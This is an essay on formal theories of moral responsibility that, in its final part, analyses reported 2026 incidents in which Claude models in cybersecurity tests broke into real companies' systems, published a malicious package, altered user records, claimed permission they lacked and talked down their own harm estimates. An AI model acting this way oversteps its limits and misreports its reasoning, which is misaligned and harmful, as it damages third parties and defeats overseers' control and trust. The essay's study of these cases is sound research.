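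### A cause that was not necessary

According to Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if and only if she meets three conditions:

- her conduct resulted from an autonomous choice
- her conduct was a causal factor for the outcome
- she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

The first two conditions resemble Vallentyne's. Braham and van Hees have no separate condition about belief because they consider only people who know the outcome of every combination of actions and are uncertain only about what the others will do. Their standard of autonomy is weak enough that someone who gives in to a terrible threat still chooses autonomously, since she is picking the better of two bad options. Only the third condition can excuse her.

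For the causal condition, they use the NESS test, which the legal theorist Richard Wright named and which goes back to H. L. A. Hart and Honoré. "NESS" stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set", and the test has three steps:

1. Find a set of conditions that actually held and that together guaranteed the outcome.
2. Remove the condition you are testing.
3. If the remaining conditions no longer guarantee the outcome, the one you removed was a cause.

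Suppose three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, though two could have done it. No single walker was necessary, but any two of them form a sufficient set, and each walker is necessary to the two sets she belongs to. So all three caused the rescue. The test also gives the right result for Vallentyne's man with the umbrella. If we remove the opening of the umbrella from the conditions that guarantee the rain, the rest still guarantee it, so he did not cause the rain.

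Greta's shot was enough to kill the victim, and without it the rest of that set would not have guaranteed his death. Her shot was therefore a cause, and so was Hugo's.

The remaining condition is harder to apply because Greta could not have changed the outcome. Braham and van Hees ask instead whether she could have avoided *contributing* to it. They define an option's *avoidance potential* as the number of situations in which an agent who takes it would not be a cause of the outcome, counting only situations that could arise if everyone else acted rationally. If Hugo is determined to shoot, only one situation can arise. Firing then has an avoidance potential of zero, and holding fire has a potential of one. If holding fire was a reasonable option, Greta is responsible for the death, and the same reasoning applies to Hugo.

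### When one bullet arrives first

The variant is harder for this approach. The form of game Braham and van Hees use records only which outcome follows from each combination of choices, so the entry for both shooting is the same whichever bullet arrives first. Beckers (2019) points out in *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility* that the NESS test would therefore count Hugo as a cause even though his bullet killed nobody. Braham and van Hees acknowledge a related problem. If one assassin poisons the victim and another plans to shoot only if there is no poison, their test counts the second assassin as a cause of the death even though he took no part in it.

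A *causal model* can represent what happens between the choice and the outcome. It consists of variables, each of which can take certain values, and an equation for each variable that depends on others. To find out what would have happened if Greta had held fire, we set her variable to "no shot", leave the other equations alone and calculate the result. For the variant, the model needs four equations:

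- Greta's bullet hits if Greta fires.
- Hugo's bullet hits if Hugo fires and Greta's bullet does not hit.
- The victim dies if Greta's bullet hits or Hugo's bullet hits.
- Greta and Hugo each fire or don't, as background circumstances determine.

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) applies the NESS test to each link in such a chain. Greta's shot guarantees that her bullet hits, and the hit guarantees the death. Hugo's shot does not guarantee a hit, because Greta's bullet gets there first, so his chain fails the test at its first link and he is not a cause.

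But chains create a new problem. Suppose Greta holds fire and Hugo kills the victim. Because Greta held fire, her bullet did not hit, which allowed Hugo's to hit, which killed the victim. Every link passes the NESS test, so her restraint counts as a cause of the death. Beckers also supposes that Greta mistakes her rifle for a flare gun and thinks a shot would warn the victim to duck, so she believes that holding fire makes his death more likely. A definition that combined chains of NESS causes with a condition about her beliefs could make her responsible for his death, even though he would also have died if she had fired.

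Beckers therefore adds the requirement that an act causes an outcome only if some alternative would not have caused the same outcome along the same chain or part of it. If Greta had fired, the chain to the victim's death would have run through her bullet alone. That chain is part of the longer one through both bullets, so her holding fire is not a cause. When she does fire, her shot is a cause, because holding fire would have led to the death only by the longer chain, which is not part of the shorter one.

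Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who helped develop causal models, instead define one event as a cause of another if changing the first would have changed the second, with some other actual facts held fixed. If we hold fixed that Hugo's bullet missed, the victim would have lived without Greta's shot, so her shot is a cause and Hugo's is not. When they fire together, we have to change both shots to save the victim, so each shot is part of a cause.

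This agrees with Beckers about the assassins but not about every case. Suppose a man loads a gun for an executioner, who decides not to fire. A marksman, who shoots only if the executioner doesn't pull the trigger, then kills the prisoner. The Halpern–Pearl definition makes the loading part of a cause, because the prisoner would have lived if the gun had been empty and the executioner had pulled the trigger. Beckers finds this unacceptable because nobody fired the loaded gun.

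### What the assassins expected

A causal model describes what happened, but responsibility also depends on what the agents believed beforehand. Suppose Greta and Hugo each have an independent 1% chance of firing, and both know this. Their shots never fail.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, ask how much more likely an act made the outcome than an alternative would have done. If Greta fires, the victim is certain to die. If she holds fire, there is a 1% chance that Hugo will kill him. The difference is 0.99. They then reduce this figure if the alternative would have cost her more:

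*degree of blameworthiness = difference in probability × (N − extra cost) ÷ N*

N must be larger than the cost of any option, and the larger N is, the less cost reduces blameworthiness. If holding fire would have cost Greta 30 units, her degree of blameworthiness falls from 0.99 to about 0.69 with N at 100, and to about 0.25 with N at 40. When she has several alternatives, her degree of blameworthiness is the highest one calculated for any of them.

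Despite its name, this measure does not imply that Greta did wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner remark that their "blameworthy" may be closer to what others call "responsible". For example, someone who diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five is, by their measure, highly blameworthy for that one death, even if diverting it was right. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as separate components of moral responsibility and leave open how to combine them.

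If each assassin is certain that the other will fire, neither can make the death any less likely, so both have a degree of zero. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept such results when the certainty is real, but doubt that it often is. They are less comfortable with the results for groups. If every member of a fishing fleet justifiably believes that the others will overfish, each may have very little blameworthiness for the collapse of the stocks, although together they could have prevented it. One remedy they suggest is to use an older measure by Halpern and Hana Chockler, 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other people who would have to change their conduct before this person's choice made the difference. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In the simultaneous case, the other assassin would have to hold fire, so Greta and Hugo would each have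 a degree of 1/2.

Beckers cannot accept that nobody is responsible when both assassins fire, however certain they were about each other. His definition takes it for granted that the agent had control over her act, and then requires that the act caused the outcome and that she believed some alternative would have done one of two things:

- made the outcome less likely
- left the outcome equally likely but made it less likely that *she* would cause it.

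If Greta knows that Hugo will fire, she fits the second description. If she held fire, the victim would still die, but she would not be one of his killers.

The order of these two clauses matters. Suppose Greta and Hugo each have a switch connected to a bomb, and Hugo thinks there is a 60% chance that Greta will turn hers on. The bomb has three detonators. One works whenever Greta's switch is on, another works if hers is on and his is off, and the third works if his is on and hers is off. Hugo turns his on, which makes an explosion certain. But if Greta's switch is on too, his plays no part in the explosion, so there is only a 40% chance that his act will cause it. Had he left his switch off, there would have been a 60% chance that he would cause the explosion, because if Greta turned hers on, his leaving his off would have helped the second detonator to work. If all that mattered was avoiding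 being a cause, Hugo would have chosen well. Beckers rightly treats this as absurd, and so gives priority to the likelihood of the explosion.

He measures degrees of responsibility by adding two numbers. The first is how much the act raised the probability of the outcome, compared with the best alternative. The second is how much it raised the probability that the agent would cause the outcome, multiplied by a weight, α, whose value he leaves open. If each assassin thinks there is a 1% chance that the other will shoot, both have a degree of 0.99 + α. If each is certain that the other will shoot, both have a degree of α.

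On Vallentyne's model, the chance that at least one of the two assassins will fire is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%. Each shot, taken by itself, raises the victim's chance of death from 1.99% to 100%, so each assassin is responsible for a shift of about 0.98. The two shifts add up to more than one because the model does not divide a fixed amount of responsibility between the assassins.

| | Fire together, each 1% likely to fire | Fire together, each certain to fire | Greta's bullet arrives first, each 1% likely to fire |
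|---|---|---|---|
| Braham and van Hees | both responsible | both responsible | both responsible |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, ignoring cost | 0.99 each | 0 each | 0.99 each, but only Greta caused the death |
| Beckers | 0.99 + α each | α each | Greta 0.99 + α, Hugo 0 |
| Vallentyne | 0.98 each | 0 each | Greta 0.98, Hugo 0.98 or 0 |

Vallentyne's last entry depends on when Hugo chooses. If he chooses at the same moment as Greta and his bullet is slower, his choice raises the chance of death as much as hers does. If her bullet is already on its way when he chooses, the victim's death is certain and Hugo's shift is zero. Beckers's verdict is the same in both cases because it depends on which bullet killed the victim, and the victim is already dead when Hugo's bullet hits. Beckers adds that Hugo is still to blame for what he did, much as Vallentyne holds the thrower with the fragile rock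 narrowly responsible for trying to break the window.

The two approaches also give different results when one assassin is more likely to fire than the other. Suppose Greta is 95% likely to fire, Hugo is 5% likely to, and both do. The victim would have had a 95% chance of living if Greta had not fired and a 5% chance if Hugo had not, so the first number in Beckers's measure is 0.95 for her and 0.05 for him. On Vallentyne's model, the chance of death was 95.25% before either chose and 100% given either shot, so each is responsible for the same increase of 0.0475. Beckers's measure matches the results of experiments by Lara Kirfel and David Lagnado, which he cites in its support. People assigned more responsibility to the agent whose act was typical when either act was enough for the outcome, and to the agent whose act was atypical when the outcome required both.

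Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, like Braham and van Hees, doubt that raising the probability of an outcome is a good test of causing it. They add that designers of autonomous agents would want an agent's dispositions to depend partly on its moral responsibility, whereas Vallentyne uses dispositions to determine what someone is responsible for.

None of these calculations requires a view about whether the victim should have lived. Suppose two nurses each give a dying patient a dose of an antidote, and either dose is enough to save the patient. The equation for the patient's recovery has the same form as the one for the victim's death, and Beckers's definition makes both nurses responsible for the recovery. Beckers says responsibility comes before praise and blame, and that defining praise and blame would also require knowing whether the outcome was good or bad, whether it was better than what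 it prevented, and what the agent sacrificed by acting.

### Causation plus knowledge

Logicians have arrived at a notion close to Vallentyne's in both name and structure. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, distinguish *causal* responsibility from *agentive* responsibility, which also requires the agent to know that her actions will, or in some cases may, bring about the outcome. They call agentive responsibility necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which they do not try to define because philosophers disagree widely about its conditions.

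They recognise three ways of being causally responsible for something that was not inevitable. An agent is *actively* responsible if her actions guaranteed the outcome whatever anyone else did. She is *passively* responsible if she could have prevented it, given what everyone else actually did. She is *contributively* responsible if she belonged to a group whose actions guaranteed it but would not have done so without hers.

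When Greta and Hugo fire together, each is actively and contributively responsible for the death, but neither is passively responsible, since the other's shot would have killed the victim anyway. Both know that a shot will kill the victim, so their active responsibility is also agentive. If Hugo fires a moment after Greta, he still counts as actively responsible for the victim's being dead by the end of the day, because his shot would have guaranteed that whatever Greta did. We could avoid this result by describing the outcome as the victim's death at the moment Greta's bullet arrived. Whether Hugo counts as actively responsible therefore depends on how finely we describe the outcome.

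The knowledge condition makes a difference only for active responsibility. Vallentyne's woman with the rigged light switch is actively responsible for the explosion in the causal sense, since flicking the switch guaranteed it. She is not agentively responsible in this way, because for all she knew the switch would only turn on the light. But in the model, agents always consider the true situation possible, and passive and contributive responsibility require no more knowledge than that, so she would be agentively responsible in both of these ways. Parker and colleagues would prefer to require that the agent thought the outcome reasonably *likely*, but their model contains no probabilities. Vallentyne's belief condition handles this case better, though the definitions Parker and colleagues give are more exact about the different ways in which an agent can bring something about.

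They also show that agents can use such notions without any moral views. Suppose several agents share an achievable goal, such as avoiding a collision or stacking some tables, but cannot communicate. If each follows a plan that could never make it passively responsible for failure, they will achieve the goal.

### Norms as a separate part

Other formal definitions do include norms, but put them in a separate component. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses the example of two factories that can dump a pollutant into a river, where 15 kilograms will kill the fish. A *deontic constraint* specifies which combinations of actions are acceptable. If each factory has 10 kilograms, they must not both dump. If each has 20, neither may dump.

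An agent is *counterfactually responsible* for violating the constraint if the violation occurred and she had an action that would have guaranteed compliance, no matter what the others did. This yields different verdicts in three cases:

| Factory A | Factory B | Both dump, and the fish die: who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 10 kg | A only |
| 10 kg | 10 kg | both |
| 20 kg | 20 kg | neither |

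In the last case, neither factory could have guaranteed that the fish would survive, because the other might have dumped its 20 kilograms. Jiang and Naumov define a *responsibility gap* as the set of all combinations of actions that violate the constraint while leaving nobody counterfactually responsible. If γ is the constraint and R₁ to Rₙ are the statements that each of the n agents is responsible, a combination belongs to the gap when this formula is true:

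*not γ, and not R₁, and … and not Rₙ*

The case with 20 kilograms each has the same structure as the simultaneous shooting, so Greta and Hugo also fall into the gap. The gap remains even if Greta decides first and Hugo sees what she does. When both fire, she could not have guaranteed the victim's survival, and by the time Hugo chose, he could no longer prevent the death. Jiang and Naumov would call Greta *second-order* responsible, that is, responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. If she had held fire, Hugo could have saved the victim, and any death would have been his responsibility. They prove that when agents act once each in a fixed sequence and the constraint can be satisfied, somebody is responsible for every violation at some order no higher than the number of agents.

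This closes the gap formally, but oddly. Greta shot a man through the heart, yet on this account she is responsible for his death only because she deprived Hugo of the chance to be responsible for it. Braham and van Hees's verdict that she contributed to the death and could have avoided doing so is much closer to the ordinary reason for holding her responsible.

A second article shows that counterfactual responsibility can differ greatly from fault. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes how one author's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit him from behind. If the uncle had driven on, there would have been no collision. Once he had braked, the lorry driver could not avoid one. The uncle is therefore the only person counterfactually responsible. This may correctly describe who had the power to prevent the collision,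 but it would be a strange reason to blame him.

Any moral content in these definitions is in the constraint. In another example, a prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the state governor support his petition. The constraint forbids every combination of choices that ends in his execution, but only because he is assumed to be innocent. Someone who thought him guilty and favoured the death penalty could accept the same table of choices and results but reject the constraint. The rest of the formal system works with any constraint. If the fish were an invasive species that the residents wanted to kill, and either factory had enough pollutant to do it, the constraint might be that at least one factory must dump. If neither dumped, both would be responsible. The logic treats the constraint, γ, as a formula that is true or false, and the proofs don't depend on its being a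 moral demand.

*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) separates the parts more fully. An agent is causally responsible for an outcome if she brought it about, informationally responsible if she did so knowingly, and motivationally responsible if she did so knowingly and on purpose. *Deontic contexts* then determine whether she deserves praise or blame. They depend on whether she *objectively* ought to have acted as she did, given how things really were, and whether she *subjectively* ought to have, given what she knew. If Greta's target is about to blow up a train but she has no way of knowing this, she may have an objective obligation to shoot him but no subjective one. If she has neither obligation, and no obligation to refrain, her act is neutral and deserves neither praise nor blame. Vallentyne's sunbather could be motivationally responsible for her tan in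 such a context.

This is close to the separation Vallentyne wanted. However, Ramírez Abarca begins by defining responsibility in general as involvement that warrants blame or praise under some normative system, which leaves no room for responsibility in the neutral context. His formulas for the three categories are better because they do not mention obligations. But they require that the agent could have prevented the outcome whatever others did, so neither Greta nor Hugo is responsible for the death when they fire together. He acknowledges that such conditions are lenient on blameworthy agents.

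### Where moral judgment can still hide

Applying a definition that contains no moral words may still require moral judgment. Braham and van Hees define a "reasonable opportunity" as one that the agent had an *eligible* option to take, and they explicitly leave it to a further normative theory to determine which options are eligible. If a driver gives up a car under threat of death and the carjacker uses it in a bank robbery, the driver is not responsible for the robbery, because refusing was not an eligible option. Similarly, not driving is an eligible option for someone taking a pleasure trip in a petrol-hungry car, but not for someone driving a woman in labour to hospital.

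Who is responsible can depend on which actions count as eligible. In an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, three workers vote on whether to give up some pay for a safety device. They will buy it if separate majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device works, and that the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the purchase, but every claim gets two votes in favour and the purchase goes ahead. Pettit concludes that only the group is responsible. Braham and van Hees reply that it depends on whether voting insincerely was eligible. If it was, each worker could have avoided contributing by voting against all three claims, so all three workers are responsible. If honesty ruled that out, none of them is, even though the votes and their effects are the same.

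Someone who wants a neutral notion can drop the eligibility requirement and ask only whether the agent had another option. Beckers does this in his 2019 talk, where he assumes for simplicity that every choice is eligible. The driver is then responsible for handing over the car, and a separate moral theory can explain why nobody should blame him. Vallentyne treats threats similarly, except that a serious threat also makes the driver's share very small.

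Choosing whom to include in the model is harder to make neutral. Suppose a friend promises to water your plant but forgets, and the plant dies. If his failure to water it was a cause of its death, so was the Queen of England's, since the plant would also have lived if she had watered it. Braham and van Hees leave her out of the game. They say this choice reflects prior moral expectations, and conclude that there is "no normatively neutral way of arriving at responsibility judgements". Similarly, a committee member who voted against a harmful decision looks innocent if the model begins with the vote, but perhaps not if it begins when she agreed to join.

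For agent-responsibility, this conclusion is too strong. The Queen knew nothing about the plant and had no reason to, so Vallentyne's belief condition excludes her without any appeal to promises. But a neighbour who saw the plant wilting and decided to do nothing can be agent-responsible for its death even though she promised nothing, because Vallentyne thinks that omissions need no special condition. The promise explains why your friend owes you a new plant and the neighbour doesn't. A neutral notion can therefore count everyone who meets the conditions as responsible, though this makes people responsible for many things that nobody would think to mention. Braham and van Hees cannot do the same, because they are defining accountability, which means being open to praise, blame or sanctions.

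Probabilities raise a similar problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not always want to use the agent's own probabilities. A drunk driver may sincerely believe he is unlikely to hit anyone, and a lazy doctor may not have read the warning that a medicine is dangerous for patients with heart conditions. They would use the probabilities the doctor should have had. Their formula accepts any probabilities, so somebody has to decide how much reading a doctor owes his patients.

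Praise requires another such decision. If Bob could have shot Tom but did nothing, the formula gives him a degree of 1 for Tom's survival. That number is unobjectionable if it describes only how much difference Bob could have made, but nobody would praise him for not shooting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore measure praise against a default action, which is often doing nothing but can be whatever people would normally expect. These expectations are partly moral, and they differ between communities.

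Moral judgment may also influence which definition people accept. Beckers cites an objection to the Halpern–Pearl definition in which a gang obeys its leader's order to join him in shooting someone. All the bullets strike together, but only the leader counts as a cause of the death under the definition. Ian Rosenberg and Clark Glymour call this "a morally intolerable result". Beckers adds his second clause because he thinks it would be unacceptable if nobody were responsible when both assassins fire. Readers who share that reaction may be thinking partly of the blame the assassins deserve.

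The same argument would be less compelling if we tested the definitions only on harmless cases. If two nurses each give a sufficient dose of antidote, it still seems clear that both helped save the patient, even if each knew the other would act. This suggests that the judgment about the assassins does not rest entirely on a wish to blame them.

Of the conditions for responsibility, autonomy receives the least formal treatment. Braham and van Hees assume that their agents can reflect on their beliefs and desires and make consistent choices. Beckers assumes control, and holds that for an AI system it is enough that the program is running correctly. These assumptions are not moral, but they leave out much of what Vallentyne means by an autonomous choice. For example, the equation for the victim's death is the same whether Greta pulls the trigger calmly or in blind panic.

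## Are AI systems agent-responsible, and what would follow?

Beckers's definition requires only a minimal notion of agency, because he wants people to be able to apply it to today's AI systems and the systems to be able to use it themselves. Vallentyne's notion requires more: an autonomous choice, a suitable causal link and a suitable belief. Several incidents involving AI agents in 2026 provide unusually detailed evidence about these conditions. AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps by giving commands to other software.

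### Four tests that reached real computers

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which versions of Claude, the company's AI model, broke into real organisations' computers during tests of their hacking skills. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional company's network. The testers told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

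- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real company's database. It repeatedly wrote that the internet around it was simulated.
- An internal research model ran its own checks, wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed copy of the internet, and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
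- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise, and it downloaded and altered user records.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a second configuration error prevented this. It went on to enter a third party's machine, and tried to give up seven more times.

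The models wrote out their reasoning between commands, and Anthropic's researchers could read it. For the first three incidents, the researchers could also question a model at any point and re-run it from there with altered evidence. They studied the fourth incident in less depth.

### A choice, or a program running correctly?

Beckers's standard of control is that the program is running correctly. All four models seem to meet it, since their break-ins did not result from crashed software. Beckers adopts this standard to avoid the dispute about free will, which is sensible for his purposes. But a payroll program also meets it, so it can't be used to distinguish agents from ordinary software.

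In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) contrasts two accounts of agency. On the *mechanistic* account, which Dai takes from Christian List and Philip Pettit, an agent represents its surroundings, has states that specify how it requires those surroundings to be, and can act when the two don't match. Many AI systems meet this standard, as does a simple robot. On the *volitional* account, which comes from Charles Taylor, agents also ask what kind of person each of their desires would make them, and their purposes are originally their own. A computer has the purpose of calculating a payroll only because somebody uses it for that. Dai argues that AI systems, however capable they become, have only purposes that people give them, and so are not agents in Taylor's sense.

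Vallentyne's standard of autonomy combines reflection, self-control and responsiveness to reasons. It falls between these accounts, but he leaves open whether an agent must also make her desires her own. Dai's argument therefore excludes AI systems only if autonomy has this further requirement. Training gives a model all its values, much as the manipulators gave Mele's little rascal new values overnight, but the model had no earlier values to replace.

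Dai also argues that language models lack control over most of the harms that concern us, because writing that one action is better than another is not the same as acting. This is a fair point about a chatbot that answers questions about imaginary dilemmas, but it doesn't apply to the 2026 agents, whose commands opened databases and deleted a user's account.

Responsiveness to reasons is easier to test in a model than in a person. Coates and Swenson ask how different things would have had to be for Marcia to leave her couch, but nobody can replay her evening with a larger fire. Anthropic's researchers could replay a situation for Claude with a similar change.

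| Model | What the researchers added | What happened in the re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | At one key point, it wrote that its target might be real 88% of the time instead of 11%, but went outside the test environment about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the computer was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by its original route, but looked for a simulated route 22% of the time |
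| Mythos 5 | A reminder to stay within the task | It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last, and 40% if it came three steps earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | It acted against the company 67% of the time instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner forbidding access | It acted against the company 23% of the time, mostly just reading |
| Research model | A clear way to give up without penalty | It always gave up soon after its target shut down |

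All three models responded to some reasons. Opus 4.7 was sensitive to whether it had permission, but not to whether the company was real. Mythos 5 was *receptive*, in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, to signs that the internet was real, but hardly *reactive* to them until they became unmistakable. Its control over its own conduct also looks weak, because it so quickly carried on despite a reminder that had usually stopped it.

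There is also some evidence of reflection. The research model wrote about 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text) on whether its surroundings were real. It always stopped its attack when the researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning stating that the surroundings were real, and never did when the inserted sentence stated the opposite. This suggests that the reasoning helped control the model's actions, although the inserted sentences were not the model's own reflection.

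Mythos 5 wrote at one point that uploading its package to the real repository would be an attack and would not be okay. It then decided that it was probably in a simulation. It could at least put a moral consideration into words, but it is less clear that it could control itself in light of one. In that respect it is more like an ordinary young child than like Vallentyne's sunbather, a competent chooser who is blind to morality, although people often imagine AI systems as something like the sunbather.

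These models therefore have, to different degrees, some of the abilities that make up autonomy. That distinguishes them from a payroll program, but it doesn't show that they choose autonomously by Vallentyne's standard, partly because he never says how much responsiveness is "reasonable".

### What did the models believe?

If a belief is just a state that represents how things are and guides action, the models had many beliefs about outcomes. Mythos 5 published its package because the target would probably install it, and tried another route whenever one failed. It is harder to tell whether the model believed the internet was simulated.

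Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) was the company's first account of the incidents. By September, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

Some of their evidence suggests that Mythos 5's stated confidence was not genuine. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when they told it that no operator would read them, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted a small chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time. But they found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being misleading, and a flat statement that the internet was real stopped it from using its original route. It may have had no settled belief on the matter.

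This matters less under Vallentyne's condition, which also covers what an agent reasonably *ought* to believe. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, while the original had clearly done so at only 1% of its steps. The same model could usually read the evidence correctly, so we can judge what it ought to have believed by its own abilities, as we would with a six-year-old, without holding it to a human standard.

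This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. The copies saw each result without the earlier part of the test, which included the testers' assurance that there was no internet access. Someone given that assurance has reason to doubt the first few signs against it. But that reason weakens as the signs accumulate, and Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions.

### Can a determined program make a difference?

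The remaining condition is the causal one, which no fully determined program can meet on Vallentyne's measure.

Random sampling does not generally exempt language models from this result. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one using a random-number generator, but most such generators are programs that always produce the same sequence from the same starting number. If we replaced the generator with a device that relies on radioactive decay, which physicists generally regard as truly random, the model's choices would shift objective chances, and it could meet Vallentyne's causal condition. Yet it is hard to believe that this replacement could turn a tool into a responsible agent, because the difference between one run and the next would come from the decay of an atom, which reflects the model's agency no better than a gust of wind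 reflects a rock thrower's.

Suppose we ignore this problem and treat the frequencies in the re-runs as objective chances. From the point where the research model recognised a real company, it stopped its attack within ten actions in 5.5% of re-runs. By stopping, it would be responsible for a shift of 0.945 toward ending the attack. Carrying on would have made it responsible for a shift of 0.055 the other way.

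Anthropic instead interprets the same figure as a sign that the model may have stopped by luck. A developer deciding whether to trust the model should follow Anthropic's interpretation, since the model usually carries on. Vallentyne's measure is of how much this particular choice contributed. But under this measure the model gets great credit for something it would rarely do again, and that credit is no more convincing here than it would be for Victor the thief if he had unexpectedly banked the money.

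It is better to use a causal test that is compatible with determinism, as Vallentyne allows others to do. On Beckers's test, for example, Mythos 5 caused the outside systems to install its package, because they would not have installed it if Mythos 5 had stopped. Determinism is also a poor reason to treat machines differently from people. If the laws of nature determine everything, then neither the program nor its programmers are responsible on Vallentyne's measure.

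### What does the false belief excuse?

If Mythos 5 had been fully justified in thinking that it was in a simulation, it would have been much like the woman with the rigged light switch. It would not have foreseen breaking into a real company, and the break-in it did expect would have been imaginary. The testers' assurance gave it that excuse at the start of the test.

The excuse became weaker as the model received more evidence and discounted it. When the researchers paused the test shortly after Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88% of its answers. About 180 actions later, the figure was around 15%, and it was close to zero by the time the model published the package. So the model was most confident that nobody could get hurt when it did the most harm, and this confidence seems to have come from its own activity.

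Mythos 5 might be responsible for its later mistake because it committed to the plan when it could still see the risk. Vallentyne's drunk man can likewise be responsible for an injury because he chose to drink. The comparison is imperfect because most people know what drinking does to their judgment, while there is no sign that the model could have predicted how several hundred more steps would affect its own. Rosen and Zimmerman would excuse the model unless it had knowingly done wrong earlier.

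Vallentyne's rule for comparing real and believed value would be too lenient here. Mythos 5 at one point estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate to 2% or less when the researchers challenged it. If an agent is responsible only for as much harm as it expected, each such revision reduces its responsibility, so the agent benefits from biased reasoning. The rule makes sense only for agents who are not responsible for their false beliefs.

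Opus 4.7's mistake was instead about permission. It knew that it was entering a real company's system, so if it chose autonomously, it was agent-responsible for doing so. Its false belief that it had permission could only excuse it from responsibility for entering *without permission*. Vallentyne's man who shoots an innocent woman has a similar excuse, but he had good evidence for his belief, while Opus 4.7 had little more than a shared name and an open connection. It initially claimed to have permission in 75% of its answers. When the researchers asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company, the model always conceded that it had none. It could have asked itself the same thing, but in re-runs it raised the issue only 1.5% of the time.

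The research model has a better excuse because it at least tested its surroundings, although it too interpreted the results in a way that let it continue.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during tests, so an accidental connection could not serve as an excuse. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

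### What a record of choices would add

Agent-responsibility would let us record whose choices led to which outcomes, without declaring any machine guilty. Part of such a record for the Mythos 5 incident might look like this.

| Choice | Who made it | Contribution to the harm | Evidence available at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the test without the usual safeguards against hacking | Anthropic | Removed a barrier that would probably have stopped the model | This was standard practice for such tests |
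| Adopting a version of Mythos 5 that had missed some training in when to stop | Anthropic | Probably made the model more likely to misbehave | Slightly worse test results, within the normal range |
| Publishing the package | Mythos 5, if it chose autonomously | Outside systems installed it | An assurance that there was no internet, and many signs that there was |

The second row needs some explanation. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model, one of which had practised on impossible tasks where it earned a reward only if it accepted failure. Employees found the version without this practice much more usable, and the two had done about equally well in safety tests, so the company chose the more usable one. It now considers this choice a mistake.

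The configuration error was also a cause. Whether anyone was agent-responsible for the open connection depends on what the people who set up the test had reason to suspect.

The record does not settle who should compensate the company whose database the model entered, because people who favour strict liability and people who require fault could start from the same table and reach different answers.

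For some purposes it is enough to say, as a sceptic may, that the last row merely describes a defective product, like a car with bad brakes. But telling a car that it has entered a private road doesn't fix its brakes, whereas a notice of that kind changed what Opus 4.7 did. The misconfigured network also can't explain why different models behaved differently. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, that model did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. Anyone who wants to prevent another incident needs to know about these differences as well as the network.

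### Does this invent an agent, and then a gap?

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. Their makers and users can't fully control or predict them, so it seems unfair to blame those people for what the machines do, but the machines are not fit to be blamed either. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007 and concluded that their use in war would be immoral.

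Some philosophers reply that there is a responsibility gap only if we first imagine the machine as an agent. If it is a tool, we can ask the usual questions about the people around it, such as whether the engineer tested it properly and whether the officer should have used it. If it really is an agent, it can be responsible itself, so there is no gap in either case. On this view, speaking of a model's "choice" creates the apparent gap by attributing the harm to an invented agent that cannot answer for it.

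The reply assumes that anything that can act can also be morally responsible, but under Vallentyne's distinction something can be an agent without being morally responsible. A machine might be agent-responsible for a break-in and still lack the moral understanding that blame requires. This would leave a gap in blame, but such gaps are familiar. When a small child loses a neighbour's rabbit, there may be nobody to blame, but her parents can still replace it.

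The objection is still a useful warning about language. Words such as "believed" and "decided" make a model sound like a person, and the evidence supports them only in a thin sense. We should also look for human choices before concluding that there is a responsibility gap. Anthropic had reported milder forms of the same misbehaviour in earlier models, so the later incidents were partly foreseeable. One of the four happened in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August. If people should have foreseen only what the evidence they had supported, it is unclear whether that evidence includes a record nobody had read.

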